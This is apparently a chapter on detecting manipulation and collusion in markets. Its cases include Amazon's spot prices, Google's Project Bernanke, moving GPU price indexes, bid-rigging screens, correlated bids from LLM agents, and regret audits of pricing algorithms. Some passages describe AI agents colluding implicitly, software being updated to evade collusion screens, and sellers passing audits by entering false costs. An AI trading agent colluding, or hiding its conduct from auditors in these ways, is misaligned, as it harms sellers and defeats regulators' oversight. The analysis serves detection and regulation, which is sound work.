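A market operator can mislead every bidder at once, because it sees their bids and publishes the price. The best-documented case in computing is Amazon's spot market, which opened in December 2009. Customers named the most they would pay per hour for a spare machine. Their machines ran as long as that maximum was above the current "spot price", which everyone paid. Amazon said the spot price changed with supply and demand but did not publish how it calculated the price.

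Agmon Ben-Yehuda, Ben-Yehuda and colleagues (2013), in *Deconstructing Amazon EC2 Spot Instance Pricing*, concluded that for most of the first half of 2010 the spot price came from a hidden reserve price that Amazon's software changed at random. They inferred this from published prices alone, using 64 price histories covering eight machine types, four regions and two operating systems.

They first calculated what share of the time the spot price was at or below each possible bid. This share usually rose in a straight line across a narrow range of prices, then bent sharply above about 95%. When they divided the prices by Amazon's fixed price for the same machine, all the Linux machines in Virginia had one common range, and those in California, Ireland and Singapore had another. Bids from thousands of customers with different needs should produce irregular curves that differ between markets,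 and would be unlikely to produce this pattern by accident.

The price movements also looked artificial. If Δ is the latest change in price, then in most of the histories that they fitted closely,

next change = −0.7 × Δ + random noise.

A rise of 1 cent was therefore followed by an average fall of 0.7 cents. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.39 times the width of the price range, or about 2 cents for a machine whose spot price moved between 40 and 45 cents. The same two numbers fitted seven of the eight machine types examined, and a simulation using them reproduced the straight lines and sharp bends.

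Other evidence also suggests that demand did not set Amazon's prices. Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues found a clear weekly cycle in the use of three IBM clouds but none in the Amazon prices they tested. If customers' bids had sometimes lifted the price above the reserve, the average price should also have been above the middle of the range, but it was up to 2% below.

Prices were above the range only 2% of the time on average, so the researchers inferred that the reserve set the price the other 98% of the time. This inference counts every price inside the range as artificial. The researchers thought it highly unlikely that a group of customers had caused the pattern by coordinating bids, because the group would have needed a large share of all 64 markets, and Amazon had to approve any purchase of more than 100 machines.

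A hidden reserve can be legitimate. It stops cheap spare machines from taking customers away from the full-price service, and changing it discourages customers from always bidding the same low amount. The reserve also appeared to move independently of the bids, so the study is not evidence that Amazon used individual customers' limits against them. In DCD's *Amazon's spotty pricing*, Agmon Ben-Yehuda objected that Amazon attributed its prices to supply and demand, and that people based research and economic plans on this. An agent that learned to bid from those prices would have learned how Amazon's software behaved rather than how its rivals bid.

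The artificial range had disappeared by October 2011, and prices looked like those of an auction with a constant minimum. Some customers later bid extremely high to avoid interruption, and prices occasionally reached 1,000 times their usual level, according to the head of an Amazon reseller. Amazon then capped spot prices at ten times the full price.

In November 2017, Amazon stopped requiring bids for EC2 Spot instances. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Spot introduces new pricing model* (2017) said prices would adjust gradually to long-term trends in supply and demand. DCD reports that a 2019 study found prices 37% to 61% higher on average after the change, though greater demand could explain some of the increase. Rich Wolski, one of the researchers, called the new system retail pricing. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Spot Instances Pricing*, Amazon now sets the prices. Customers can still state a maximum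 price.

### A go-between that sees several limits

A go-between that bids for several principals knows all their limits and can lower the price without their agreement. Suppose one company bids for both A and B in the earlier second-price auction, while C bids through somebody else. If the company withholds B's bid, the provider receives $2.10 instead of $2.80, but the company can still charge A $2.80 and keep the 70-cent difference. A pays no more than in an honest auction, and B would have lost anyway, so neither has an obvious reason to complain.

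The company can also use the 70 cents to win other auctions. If a rival's customer bids $3.00 for another hour, the company can bid $3.01 for B, charge B its limit of $2.80 and cover the remaining 20 cents. B then gets the hour even though it is worth more to the rival's customer.

Texas and other American states describe such a scheme in a lawsuit they filed against Google in December 2020. Google owned an advertising exchange that then used second-price auctions. It also bid there for many advertisers, and normally entered their two highest bids. The states allege that from 2013, under a programme called Project Bernanke, Google lowered or withheld the second bid, so websites received less for their advertising space. They say Google charged the advertisers as before, pooled the difference and used it to raise bids in auctions its advertisers would otherwise have lost. The *Wall Street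 Journal* reported in 2021 that Google expected the programme to bring in $230 million in 2013, according to an internal document. Google acknowledged the programme in a court filing but denied that it was improper, and said that other companies' buying tools held comparable data.

The evidence is a gap between what the buyer paid and what the seller received, along with bids that the go-between collected but never submitted. A seller can't see either from its own auctions alone. Both can have innocent causes, since go-betweens charge fees and some hold an internal auction and pass on only the winning bid to save processing. A fee is harder to explain innocently if it is high when the second-highest bidder is also the go-between's client and low or negative otherwise.

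The same conflict could arise if one company runs the trading agents of many compute buyers, because the company may be able to read every limit in the agents' instructions.

### Moving a price index

A trader can also profit from a false price without fooling the person it trades with. CME Group's planned compute futures would pay out according to an index of GPU rents. A trader that bought 1,000 contracts of 730 GPU-hours each would gain $73,000 if the index settled 10 cents higher.

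Suppose an index uses the prices of five providers, which are $2.30, $2.40, $2.50, $2.60 and $2.70. The average and the median are both $2.50. If the cheapest provider raises its price to $2.80, both become $2.60. The provider may lose a day's rentals on 100 chips, or about $5,500 in revenue, but it earns $73,000 if it holds the 1,000 contracts and they settle on that day's index.

| Price of the provider that started at $2.30 | Average of the five prices | Median |
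|---|---|---|
| $2.30 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| $2.80 | $2.60 | $2.60 |
| $5.00 | $3.04 | $2.60 |

The median limits the damage from an extreme price but gives no protection against a moderate one. LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark based on banks' own estimates, had the same weakness. It discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the estimates, yet banks still influenced it, and in 2012 Barclays agreed to pay penalties of about $450 million. In the GPU example, settling the contracts on a monthly average helps more. If the provider raised its price for one day out of 30, the contracts would gain only about $2,400, less than the lost rent.

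Silicon Data, whose indexes the CME contracts would use, describes its H100 index as combining prices from many rental platforms after adjusting for chip version, location and platform. Using many sources makes each one less influential, unless they all follow the same few large suppliers. The adjustments make different rentals comparable, but they can't identify prices posted just to move the index. Distorting an index of advertised prices costs little because nobody has to rent at those prices. Completed rentals are better evidence, but two companies with the same owner can rent chips to each other at $2.80 and lose only the fees.

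A manipulated index should rise shortly before settlement and fall back afterwards, with the movement caused by a trader that holds many contracts. A real shortage could cause the same rise, especially if a large customer books most of one provider's chips for a few days. The direction of the trader's bet helps to distinguish the two. A provider that wants protection against falling rents sells futures, so it loses money on them when the index rises. A provider that buys futures profits from the rise, so it is more suspicious if it raises its own prices just before settlement.

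## What can bid records reveal about collusion?

Governments buy roads, bridges and school buildings by auction, and economists have spent decades searching the records of those auctions for collusion. Their statistical tests, called screens, help investigators decide which firms or auctions to examine first, but they can't prove collusion.

The bidders in these auctions are sellers, so the lowest bid wins and a firm's limit is its cost. A ring of builders tries to push bids up, while a ring of agents buying GPU-hours tries to push them down. Most screens work in either case, although researchers developed and tested them on human bidders.

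### Losing bids that ignore cost

A contractor five miles from a job can normally do it more cheaply than one fifty miles away. If firms bid honestly, closer firms should be more likely to win, and to rank higher when they lose. A firm that submits a fake bid to protect a partner only has to lose, so it has little reason to work out what the job would cost.

Porter and Zona (1993), in *Detection of Bid Rigging in Procurement Auctions*, found that in auctions for state highway contracts, several members of a bid-rigging ring bid on most jobs, but only one bid seriously each time. Among firms outside the ring, both the bids and their order from lowest to highest were related to measures of cost, but the order of the ring's losing bids was not.

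*Deciding Between Competition and Collusion* (Bajari and Ye, 2003) describes how Porter and Zona fitted one statistical model to the identity of the winner and another to the full ranking of bids. If every firm competes, each cost factor should have the same weight in both models. The method worked partly because the bidding ring left some firms out, so the researchers had honest bids for comparison.

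### Bids that move together

Bajari and Ye looked for links between pairs of firms. They studied contracts to seal road surfaces in Minnesota, North Dakota and South Dakota from 1994 to 1998. For 138 auctions, they could divide each bid by an engineer's estimate of the job's cost. They then explained this ratio with factors such as the firm's distance from the job, how much of its capacity was in use and how much of its earlier work was in the same state. A bid's residual is the part that these factors don't explain.

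Bajari and Ye ran the same two kinds of test that Aryal and Gabrielli later used in California. The first is for conditional independence, which means that honest firms' residuals should be unrelated. They calculated the correlation *r* between two firms' residuals across the *n* auctions in which both had bid, and then

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)) × √(*n* − 3).

For an honest pair, *z* falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time. Firms 2 and 4 both bid in 67 auctions, and their residuals had a correlation of −0.52, which gives a *z* of −4.66. Two firms could produce a negative correlation by agreeing that one would bid high whenever it was the other's turn to win.

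Four of the 23 pairs failed this test, when about one would be expected to fail by chance. But three of those four pairs had bid against each other no more than two or three times a year on average, and people in the industry said these firms worked in different parts of the market.

Only one pair of firms, 2 and 5, failed the second test, which is for exchangeability (equal responses to similar rivals). Firm 2's owner had gone to prison for bid rigging in the 1980s, and firm 5's owner had paid a fine for rigging bids with firm 2.

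Bajari and Ye judged competition to be by far the likelier explanation, even though that history makes the result look convincing. They asked two experts, with more than 50 years in the business between them, what profit margins were plausible. If either suspected pair had colluded, the bids would have implied margins much higher than the experts thought possible. Bajari and Ye did not treat this as definitive proof of competition.

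If a test omits something that affects firms' costs, many honest firms can look guilty. When Bajari and Ye first ran the tests, they did not account for a firm's experience in each state, and many pairs of firms failed. Contractors who saw the pattern immediately suggested that familiarity with state regulations explained it. Anyone screening a compute market would need similar help from people who know that market.

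A ring can also pass both tests, for example if every firm in the market adds 10% to its competitive bid. Bajari and Ye knew of no documented ring that had deliberately done this, but software could do it more easily than a group of contractors.

### Bids that are too alike

A variance screen flags bids that differ too little. Suppose a ring has chosen a firm to win a job for $100,000, and its partners submit $103,000, $104,000 and $105,000. The standard deviation of the four bids is about 2% of their average. Four firms that work out their costs separately might bid $100,000, $108,000, $116,000 and $128,000, which raises the figure to about 11%. The ring's bids are closer together because the partners based theirs on the winner's bid instead of their own costs.

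Prices that vary too little over time can also be a sign of collusion, since a ring may be slow to change a price its members had to negotiate. Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues reported in 2006 that after one bid-rigging conspiracy collapsed, the average price fell by 16% and its standard deviation rose by more than 200%.

This screen is simple to run because it needs only the bids. But honest agents can easily trigger it, for example when they all take their limits from the same posted rental rate.

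### Missing near misses

In the ring example, nobody bids between $100,000 and $103,000, so the winner could have asked for $102,000 and still won. An honest firm that regularly saw such gaps would raise its bids, so the gaps suggest that winners are not trying to earn as much as they can from each auction. A ring might leave such gaps to make sure the chosen firm wins.

*Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2022) builds a test on this idea. Suppose a firm bids $100,000 and wins 30% of the time, for average revenue of $30,000 per auction. If it raises its bid by 2%, it will earn more if its chance of winning stays above 29.4%. This holds whatever the firm's costs, because winning fewer jobs can only reduce them. The test therefore requires no estimate of limits, only the assumption that no job has a negative cost. It also works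 when firms have private information about each other and their costs are correlated.

Chassang and colleagues applied it to about 7,100 auctions held by Japanese cities and 78,000 by the national infrastructure ministry. In the city auctions, half of the losing bids were within 2% of the reserve price from the winning bid, but very few were nearly equal to it.

The gap appears to be related to collusion. It was much clearer among bids above 90% of the reserve price than among bids below 80%. Japan's competition authority had investigated four rings of suppliers in the national data, one each for traffic signs, bridges, concrete and floodgates. In three of them, the gap disappeared once the investigation began. Unlike the others, the concrete suppliers at first denied the charges, and they seem to have kept colluding for some time.

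In the city of Tsuchiura, for example, a firm could have raised its bid by 0.08% with almost no effect on its chance of winning. The test shows with 95% confidence that no more than 87% of the bids could have been competitive. A firm that cut its bid by 2% would have raised its chance of winning from 22.6% to 66.2%. Very low costs might give a firm good reason not to raise its bid, and very high costs might give it good reason not to cut it, but few firms can have both reasons. If every competitive firm's markup over cost was between 2.5% and 50%, no more than 40% of the bids could have been competitive.

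The result for Tsuchiura is stronger than most. When Chassang and colleagues pooled all the auctions and considered only small increases, they found very little, probably because honest auctions hid the rigged ones. They assume that winning one job does not change a firm's later costs.

For buyers of compute, the test must also assume a maximum for the buyer's limit, because the limit has no natural one. Suppose a buyer's agent bids $2.00 for a GPU-hour and wins 50% of the time, and a bid of $1.96 would have won 49.5% of the time. The higher bid is sensible only if the hour is worth at least $5.96 to the buyer. A posted price of $2.50 for the same chip would make that hard to believe, but most datasets don't include posted prices.

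### Close contests and second rounds

Firms in a bidding ring often take turns winning, but honest firms can show the same pattern, because a firm that has just won a large job has less spare capacity and will bid higher on the next one. In Bajari and Ye's data, a firm at full capacity bid higher than an idle one by about 17% of the engineer's cost estimate.

Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion*, separate the two explanations by looking only at auctions in which the winning and losing bids were very close. A busy firm may bid high and usually lose, but if firms are competing, it has about an even chance of winning when its bid is almost the same as its rival's. Firms that narrowly win should therefore be as busy on average as firms that narrowly lose. If the narrow winners regularly have the least work, the firms are probably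 taking turns.

Japan's national auctions allow another test of this kind. The ministry keeps its reserve price secret, and if every bid is above it, the ministry announces the lowest bid and asks the firms to bid again, which happened in about a quarter of the auctions. Chassang and colleagues report that Kei Kawai and Jun Nakabayashi used the correlation between bids in the first and later rounds to detect collusion. Two competitors whose first bids were almost equal should often change places in the second round. If the firm with the lowest first bid stays lowest in auction after auction, the others may already know that it is supposed to win.

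A compute marketplace could run both tests on its own records. It would need many close auctions between the same agents, and it would have to hold a second round only when the first-round bids failed to meet a secret reserve price.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier can combine several of these signs. Researchers train it on auctions known to be rigged or honest, using measurements such as the spread of the bids, and it learns which combinations separate the two groups. García Rodríguez and colleagues compared several such methods in 2022, according to *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information* (Kudva, Dowling and Aswani, 2025).

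A classifier can work without an estimate of bidders' hidden limits, but its training requires confirmed cases of collusion, which come from bidding rings that were caught. No comparable collection of cases appears to exist for markets between AI agents. A classifier trained on road builders' bids might treat the speed and regularity of software as signs of collusion.

The harm from a mistake in detecting collusion depends on how the market uses the result. Kudva and colleagues designed an auction in which bidders labelled as colluders can buy only what the others leave. They found that wrongly labelling an honest bidder did more harm than missing a colluder.

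### How much each screen needs to know about limits

Only the last step of Bajari and Ye's method requires an estimate of what each firm's costs actually were. The other screens need less.

| Screen | What it needs to know about limits | Honest behaviour that could trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Losing bids unrelated to cost | Factors that affect cost, such as distance | Firms bid carelessly on jobs they don't expect to win |
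| Correlated residuals or unequal responses to rivals | All the important cost factors that firms can see | Two firms use the same supplier |
| Low variance | Nothing | Firms have similar costs or follow the same posted price |
| Missing near misses | A minimum for sellers' costs or a maximum for buyers' limits | Firms are thinking about later auctions |
| Close contests and second rounds | Nothing | There are too few close bids, so chance decides the result |
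| Trained classifier | Nothing, but it needs confirmed cases | The market differs from the one in the training data |

A screen that needs nothing beyond the bid records avoids the identification problem only by looking for habits that honest bidders are unlikely to share, so it can't detect a ring with different habits.

### When firms learn about the test

Competition authorities in Brazil, South Korea, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States have adopted screens to detect collusion in bidding data, as Chassang and colleagues note. Firms therefore have a reason to learn how the screens work.

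In *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2023) measured how firms respond when they learn that their bids have failed a test for collusion. Their test adapted the idea of close contests to auctions that Japan's infrastructure ministry decides on both quality and price. It identified 242 construction firms whose bids were inconsistent with competition. They then sent a randomly chosen group of these firms letters explaining the test and telling them they had failed it.

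After the letters, the same test no longer found evidence of collusion among the firms that had received one, though it still did among the other firms. The researchers rejected the hypothesis that the letters had made no difference at the 1% significance level.

But the firms had probably not started to compete. The level of their bids did not change significantly. More firms bid above the reserve price, where they had no chance of winning, and narrow winners still tended to have less work in hand than narrow losers. Kawai and Nakabayashi conclude that the firms went on colluding and hid the evidence. They suggest that regulators be careful about sharing the details of a test with the firms it has flagged.

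Screens for AI agents face the same difficulty, perhaps sooner, because a software company can update every customer's agent at once, while a builder has to persuade its partners to change how they bid. A market operator could disclose that it runs screens but keep some of the tests and all of the thresholds secret.

### Normal bids that rise and fall together

The seller can lose money even if each agent's bids, taken alone, look exactly like an honest competitor's, when the agents' bids rise and fall together. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, preprint, July 2026) illustrates this with a first-price auction between two bidders. Suppose each agent's bids are spread evenly between zero and $3.00, and the seller receives the higher bid.

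| How the two bids are related | Average price if bids run from 0 to 1 | Average price if bids run from $0 to $3.00 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2/3 | $2.00 |
| Always identical | 1/2 | $1.50 |
| One is high when the other is low | 3/4 | $2.25 |

When the bids are independent and one agent bids low, the other often bids higher. When they are identical, both agents bid low at the same time, and the seller loses a quarter of its revenue. The last row may be surprising, since human rings often profit by taking turns. In those rings, the members whose turn it isn't bid too low to matter. Here, each agent makes the same range of bids as before, so taking turns guarantees that one of them is high.

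A test that uses only one agent's record can't detect any of this, because the record is the same whether or not the agent's bids depend on its rival's. If the test wrongly flags 5% of honest agents, it will also flag 5% of agents whose bids depend on a rival's, however long the record is. The same argument applies to any check of whether one agent's prices are too high or too low. Xu and colleagues also argue that tests of regret (how much an agent would have gained by bidding differently) can miss this conduct.

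A test that compares pairs of agents can detect collusion. In simulated auctions where two of the eight bidders had bids that moved together, such a test caught the pair every time, while tests of single agents did no better than chance. The result for single-agent tests therefore doesn't apply to procurement screens that compare a firm with its rivals, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

Reducing the seller's revenue doesn't always increase the agents' profit. If an outsider always bids $0.90 for an item worth $1.00 to each of the two agents, the agents earn less when they make their bids identical, because they beat the outsider less often. In Xu and colleagues' simulations where the outsiders' bids also varied unpredictably, the agents gained in every case tried.

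### Two bidders with the same model

This kind of dependence can arise without a plan if two companies unknowingly use trading agents built on the same language model.

Xu and colleagues tested this with 20 language models from 19 developers. They gave each model three sets of instructions, making 60 agents, and had the agents bid for invented orders in a first-price auction. Each agent bid in 200 rounds at each of five temperature settings, which control how random a model's output is. The researchers then removed the part of each bid that the order's features, such as size and urgency, could explain, and compared the residuals.

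At a temperature of 0.3, the average correlation between two agents using the same model was +0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.030 to 0.078. Between agents using different models it was +0.0001. These figures assume an auditor that sees all six features of an order and allows for their interactions. An auditor that saw only two features would have found +0.110 for agents using the same model and +0.023 for agents using different models. About half of the apparent link between agents using the same model therefore came from information that this auditor did not account for.

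The effect is small. Suppose two agents' bids follow a bell curve around $2.00 with a standard deviation of 20 cents. Compared with independent bids, the seller would lose about 11 cents a sale if the bids were identical, and 0.3 cents if their correlation were 0.053.

The effect also varied by developer, with averages ranging from −0.05 to +0.17. The interval for the well-informed auditor excluded zero at only one of the five temperatures, 0.3. But the correlation tended to fall as the temperature rose, from +0.070 at a temperature of 0 to about zero at 1.0 and above (*p* = 0.002 for the trend). Xu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a higher temperature. However, more randomness made the bids more erratic, which a principal might not want. Many of the 20 models were also small or already old, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

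Different models may agree more when there is a right answer to find. Xu and colleagues cite a forecasting study in which the errors of three independently developed models had correlations of 0.77 to 0.78. Bidding for a GPU-hour involves little guesswork about its quality, but an agent that bids for a dataset has to estimate how useful it will be. That is closer to forecasting, so bids for data may move together even when the agents use different models, though nobody appears to have tested this.

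### Why more data may not help

An investigator who compares pairs of agents has to choose the level of correlation above which a pair is suspicious. In theory, this threshold can be lower for a longer record, because chance correlations shrink with more rounds. Xu and colleagues checked whether this works in a real market.

The bid data come from auctions on Ethereum, a blockchain that adds a new block of transactions every few seconds. Specialists called block builders assemble possible blocks and bid to have theirs added. The bids are public, and each builder keeps the same identity over time. The data cover 24 days and include 77,684 bids from 39 builders.

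Among pairs of builders that had met in at least 1,000 auctions, 5% had residuals with a correlation above +0.909. If the builders had bid independently, 5% of pairs would have had a correlation above +0.050 by chance. A screen with a false-positive rate of 5% would therefore need a threshold of about +0.9.

Some builders run several identities, which is lawful and common. After Xu and colleagues removed the pairs known to share an operator, the threshold fell to +0.81. It fell to +0.50 when they also removed pairs that submitted bids at the same moments, assuming that these pairs shared equipment. Even +0.50 is about 20 times the threshold that chance correlations would require in a long record.

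More data did not lower the threshold when Xu and colleagues calculated the correlations from samples of different sizes for 55 pairs that had met at least 3,000 times.

| Auctions used per pair | Correlation that 5% of pairs exceed | The same figure if bids were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.910 | 0.153 |
| 300 | 0.902 | 0.085 |
| 1,000 | 0.898 | 0.050 |
| 3,000 | 0.893 | 0.028 |

The right-hand column falls because larger samples contain less noise. The middle column barely moves because the similarity between builders is real. Some builders may, for example, receive the same customers' transactions. A longer record measures that similarity more precisely but doesn't show whether collusion caused it.

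A ring could do a lot of damage without crossing the threshold. Xu and colleagues estimate that five builders with a correlation of +0.50 would cost the sellers 4.6% of their revenue, and two builders would cost them 0.5%. At a correlation of about +0.9, the losses would be 10.6% with five builders and 0.9% with two.

These thresholds depend on the assumption that the remaining pairs are honest, which nobody has verified. If some were colluding, the true threshold for honest builders could be lower. The timing filter could also have removed genuine competitors, in which case +0.50 is too low.

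### Counting independent bidders

The screen would first flag bidders who were not colluding. Five pairs of identities had correlations of up to +0.992 and hardly ever outbid each other, as members of a ring of this kind would, but each pair belonged to a single operator bidding lawfully under two names.

Xu and colleagues therefore suggest that a regulator could count the independent decision-makers in the market instead of trying to distinguish a ring from one operator with several identities. If there are three, sellers have a problem whether or not anybody is breaking the law.

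Xu and colleagues measured market concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the bidders' market shares. Four bidders with a quarter of the market each give an index of 0.25. If two of them belong to one company, their combined share is a half, and the index rises to 0.375. Xu and colleagues had no data on final sales, so they used each bidder's share of leading bids on one day.

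| How bidders are counted | Number | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each identity separately | 40 | 0.0655 | 15.3 |
| Known operators combined | 23 | 0.2277 | 4.4 |
| Known operators and similar bidders combined | 20 | 0.2782 | 3.6 |

Combining the identities that belong to each known operator raises the index by 247.5%, and also combining identities that bid alike raises it by 324.5%. The market has closer to four competitors than the dozens it seems to have.

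Correlation is a fairly good guide to common ownership. With a threshold of +0.80, it found 23 of 24 pairs known to share an operator and wrongly flagged 5.4% of the other pairs. But those 24 pairs belonged to only six operators, so accuracy could differ considerably elsewhere. The method is much less reliable without ownership labels. At one setting, it split one operator's five identities into different groups and merged two operators that together placed 17.5% of the leading bids.

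The labels cover only 24 of the 48 builders, and a builder that never won a block can't have one. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that block builders do not run language models. Their experiment shows that two agents with the same model can have related bids, and their market data show that a screen can struggle to pick out related bidders, but no one has yet shown both in a single market.

Identities with the same operator had a median correlation of +0.906, which suggests counting them as one bidder. The median for two agents with the same language model was only +0.053, so a regulator that counted every customer of one model developer as a single bidder would greatly overstate the concentration of the market. Two companies that buy the same finished trading agent, with the same instructions and settings, could fall anywhere between those figures. The market operator would have to measure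 how closely their bids move together before deciding whether to count them as one bidder or two.

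## Can an agent be audited without knowing its limit?

An auditor who can't see an agent's limit can still check whether the agent's prices would make sense under any plausible limit. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) turns this check into a statistical test for sellers that use pricing software. The auditor needs the seller's own record, but not its source code or its rivals' prices. A seller can pass the test no matter what its rivals do.

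By their definition, a seller competes if its prices are close to the most profitable response to the market it faces. They measure how far it falls short with calibrated regret. This is the largest average gain the seller could have made from any fixed rule that replaces each price it chose with another, such as "charge $2.60 whenever you charged $3.00, but keep charging $2.00 when you charged $2.00". If the seller has cost *c*, charged *p*ₜ in round *t* and would have sold *x*ₜ(*p*) at price *p*, then its regret is the highest value that any rule *σ* gives to the average over all rounds of

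(*σ*(*p*ₜ) − *c*) *x*ₜ(*σ*(*p*ₜ)) − (*p*ₜ − *c*) *x*ₜ(*p*ₜ).

Collusion produces regret because this calculation holds the rivals' prices fixed. Suppose two providers with identical chips and costs of $1.00 both charge $3.00. Each wins half the customers, so each earns $1.00 per customer on average. At $2.99, a provider would win every customer and earn $1.99, so its regret is $0.99. It may stay at $3.00 because it fears a price war, but that doesn't reduce the regret measured in the audit.

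Sellers may still react to the same news. If two providers both raise prices on Monday mornings because demand is higher, neither has any regret as long as each charges its best price for that time.

### Why one best fixed price is too weak a comparison

A simpler measure is how much more the seller would have earned by charging a single price throughout. Many learning algorithms guarantee that this kind of regret shrinks towards zero, but an audit based on it misses some collusion.

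In an example from Hartline and colleagues, two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and each buyer's value for each product is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the sellers competed, they would charge about 0.50 and 0.55. Suppose instead that both charge 0.66, but seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less and charges them 0.30.

| Seller 1's prices | Its average profit per buyer |
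|---|---|
| 0.30 for the buyers it recognises, 0.66 for the rest | 0.178 |
| The best single price, about 0.52 | 0.177 |
| 0.30 for the buyers it recognises, 0.60 for the rest | 0.191 |

No single price would earn seller 1 more than its current strategy, so it has no regret by the simpler measure. Its profit from the buyers it recognises offsets the profit it gives up on the others. Calibrated regret captures this loss because a replacement rule can change the 0.66 price while keeping the 0.30 price.

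Hartline and colleagues proved in their 2025 refinement of the audit that the simpler measure can fail even if no seller has private information. One common type of learning algorithm favours whichever price would have earned the most so far. A rival can steer it into charging more than the competitive price in a substantial share of rounds. Both sellers then earn more than they would under competition, and neither has regret compared with a single price.

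Such algorithms don't necessarily collude when they interact. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) reports simulations of a million rounds in which two standard algorithms with this guarantee settled on the competitive price. But it proves that the guarantee alone does not rule out arbitrarily high prices.

Testing for calibrated regret is a reliable safeguard only if the auditor checks every seller. A rival can steer a seller with no calibrated regret into charging a high price. Hartline and colleagues point out that the rival would then have regret and fail its own audit.

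### How the audit works

In each round, the seller's software has to record the price it posted, how much it sold, and the probability it assigned to each possible price. The auditor uses these probabilities to estimate sales at prices the seller didn't post. The estimate for the posted price is the quantity sold divided by the probability of posting that price, and the estimate for every other price is zero.

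Suppose a provider posts $3.00 in 90% of rounds and $2.50 in 10%, and would sell 0.6 GPU-hours on average at $2.50. In the rounds when it posts $2.50, the estimate for that price averages 0.6/0.1 = 6. In the other rounds the estimate is zero, so the average over all rounds is 0.6, the correct value. But each single estimate is far off, so the auditor needs many of them.

The auditor then takes each price the seller used, finds the replacement that would have earned the most, and adds up the gains. It does this for every cost it considers possible and keeps the lowest total, the one most favourable to the seller. It then adds a margin of error and passes the seller if the result is no more than twice the target level of regret. The margin is large when the record is short or rarely includes some prices, so a competitive seller can fail for lack of evidence.

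The 2024 version requires the software to give every price on its list some chance of being chosen in every round. Any algorithm can meet this requirement by occasionally choosing a price at random. With 20 possible prices and a minimum chance of 0.1% each, it would choose at random in 2% of rounds.

Hartline and colleagues dropped the requirement in 2025 because a seller may have good reasons to avoid some prices. If a price had no chance of being posted, the auditor assumes that sales at that price would have matched those at the nearest lower price that the seller might have posted. If there is no lower price, the auditor assumes the highest possible sales. These assumptions give the highest regret consistent with the record, so the seller has to show that its regret is low.

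A provider that charged $3.00 all year would almost certainly fail, because the auditor would assume it could have sold just as many GPU-hours at $3.50. Cloud companies with fixed price lists would therefore have to experiment with their prices to pass.

If the seller hasn't recorded the probability of each price, the auditor can estimate it from how often that price appears over a period. This works only if the software changes its behaviour slowly, and Hartline and colleagues leave open how to check that it does.

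### How much data the audit needs

Suppose there are *k* possible prices, the highest is *P*, the target regret is *r*, the acceptable chance of error is *α*, and every price the seller uses has at least a probability *q* in each round. Hartline and colleagues prove that the audit is reliable after

2 ln(2*k*²/*α*) × (*kP*/*r*)² × (1/*q* + 1)²

rounds. With ten prices up to $4.00, a target regret of 10 cents, a 5% chance of error and a minimum probability of 5%, that comes to about 1.2 billion rounds. A provider that set a new price every minute would need more than 2,000 years. A large website that charged AI companies' crawlers for 1,000 pages a second, with prices and a target in the same proportions, would need about two weeks.

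The formula gives a number of rounds that is certain to be enough, though fewer may be enough. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is large and recommend the audit for online markets with very frequent trades. Pay-per-page access looks like the best fit among the markets for compute and data. Long-term GPU rentals seem far too infrequent for the audit to work.

### When the auditor doesn't know the cost

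Suppose a provider sells 4 − *p* GPU-hours per round at a price of *p* dollars, and each hour costs it $1.00. Its profit is (*p* − 1)(4 − *p*), which reaches a maximum of $2.25 at a price of $2.50. At a price of $3.00 it earns $2.00, so its regret is $0.25.

A provider with a cost of $2.00 would be right to charge $3.00, because its profit, (*p* − 2)(4 − *p*), is highest at that price. For any cost *c*, the regret from charging $3.00 is (2 − *c*)²/4, which is zero when *c* is $2.00. The first provider therefore passes if the auditor accepts $2.00 as a possible cost.

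| Highest cost the auditor accepts | Lowest regret for a price of $3.00 |
|---|---|
| $1.00 | $0.25 |
| $1.50 | $0.06 |
| $1.80 | $0.01 |
| $2.00 | $0.00 |

This weakness matters less if customers readily switch between sellers. In the earlier example of two providers with identical chips, a price of $3.00 is free of regret only if the cost is at least $2.98.

Hartline and colleagues showed in simulations that a seller can pass in this way without trying to deceive anyone. The simulations used the same costs and range of buyers as the earlier example, but neither seller could recognise particular buyers. Both sellers used Q-learning to choose among 19 prices for a million rounds, and each algorithm used its seller's true cost. In most of the 100 runs, the sellers settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the 0.50 and 0.55 of the most profitable competitive outcome.

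Seller 1's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, an auditor who knew the true cost would catch the seller, but one who accepted costs up to 0.3 would pass it. A longer record doesn't help, because the regret at the wrong cost shrinks towards zero, apart from what the algorithm's continuing experiments add, while the regret at the true cost does not.

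The regret in this example was also small, at 0.012, or about 7% of seller 1's profit. The auditor therefore needs a low threshold to detect it, and halving the target regret roughly quadruples the data the formula requires.

This is why Hartline and colleagues want auditors to accept only costs that an inquiry has found reasonable for the industry. They see the audit as a *per se* rule, which in American antitrust law bans a practice outright, and the inquiry into costs as an application of the rule of reason, which considers the circumstances. They also suggest requiring outside suppliers' pricing software to log the cost that each customer enters. A log would have exposed the Q-learning sellers, whose software had their true costs, but a seller that wanted to cheat could enter a false cost.

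Compute providers are harder to audit because the audit assumes that a seller's cost stays the same, while a provider's limit rises and falls with demand. If the auditor used a range wide enough to cover shortages, it would miss a lot of overcharging when demand is low. The auditor could group the rounds by how scarce chips were and use a narrower range for each group, but each group would need enough data.

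### A version for buyers

Hartline and colleagues designed their audits for sellers. The version for buyers described here is an inference from the seller's case, and they have not tested it.

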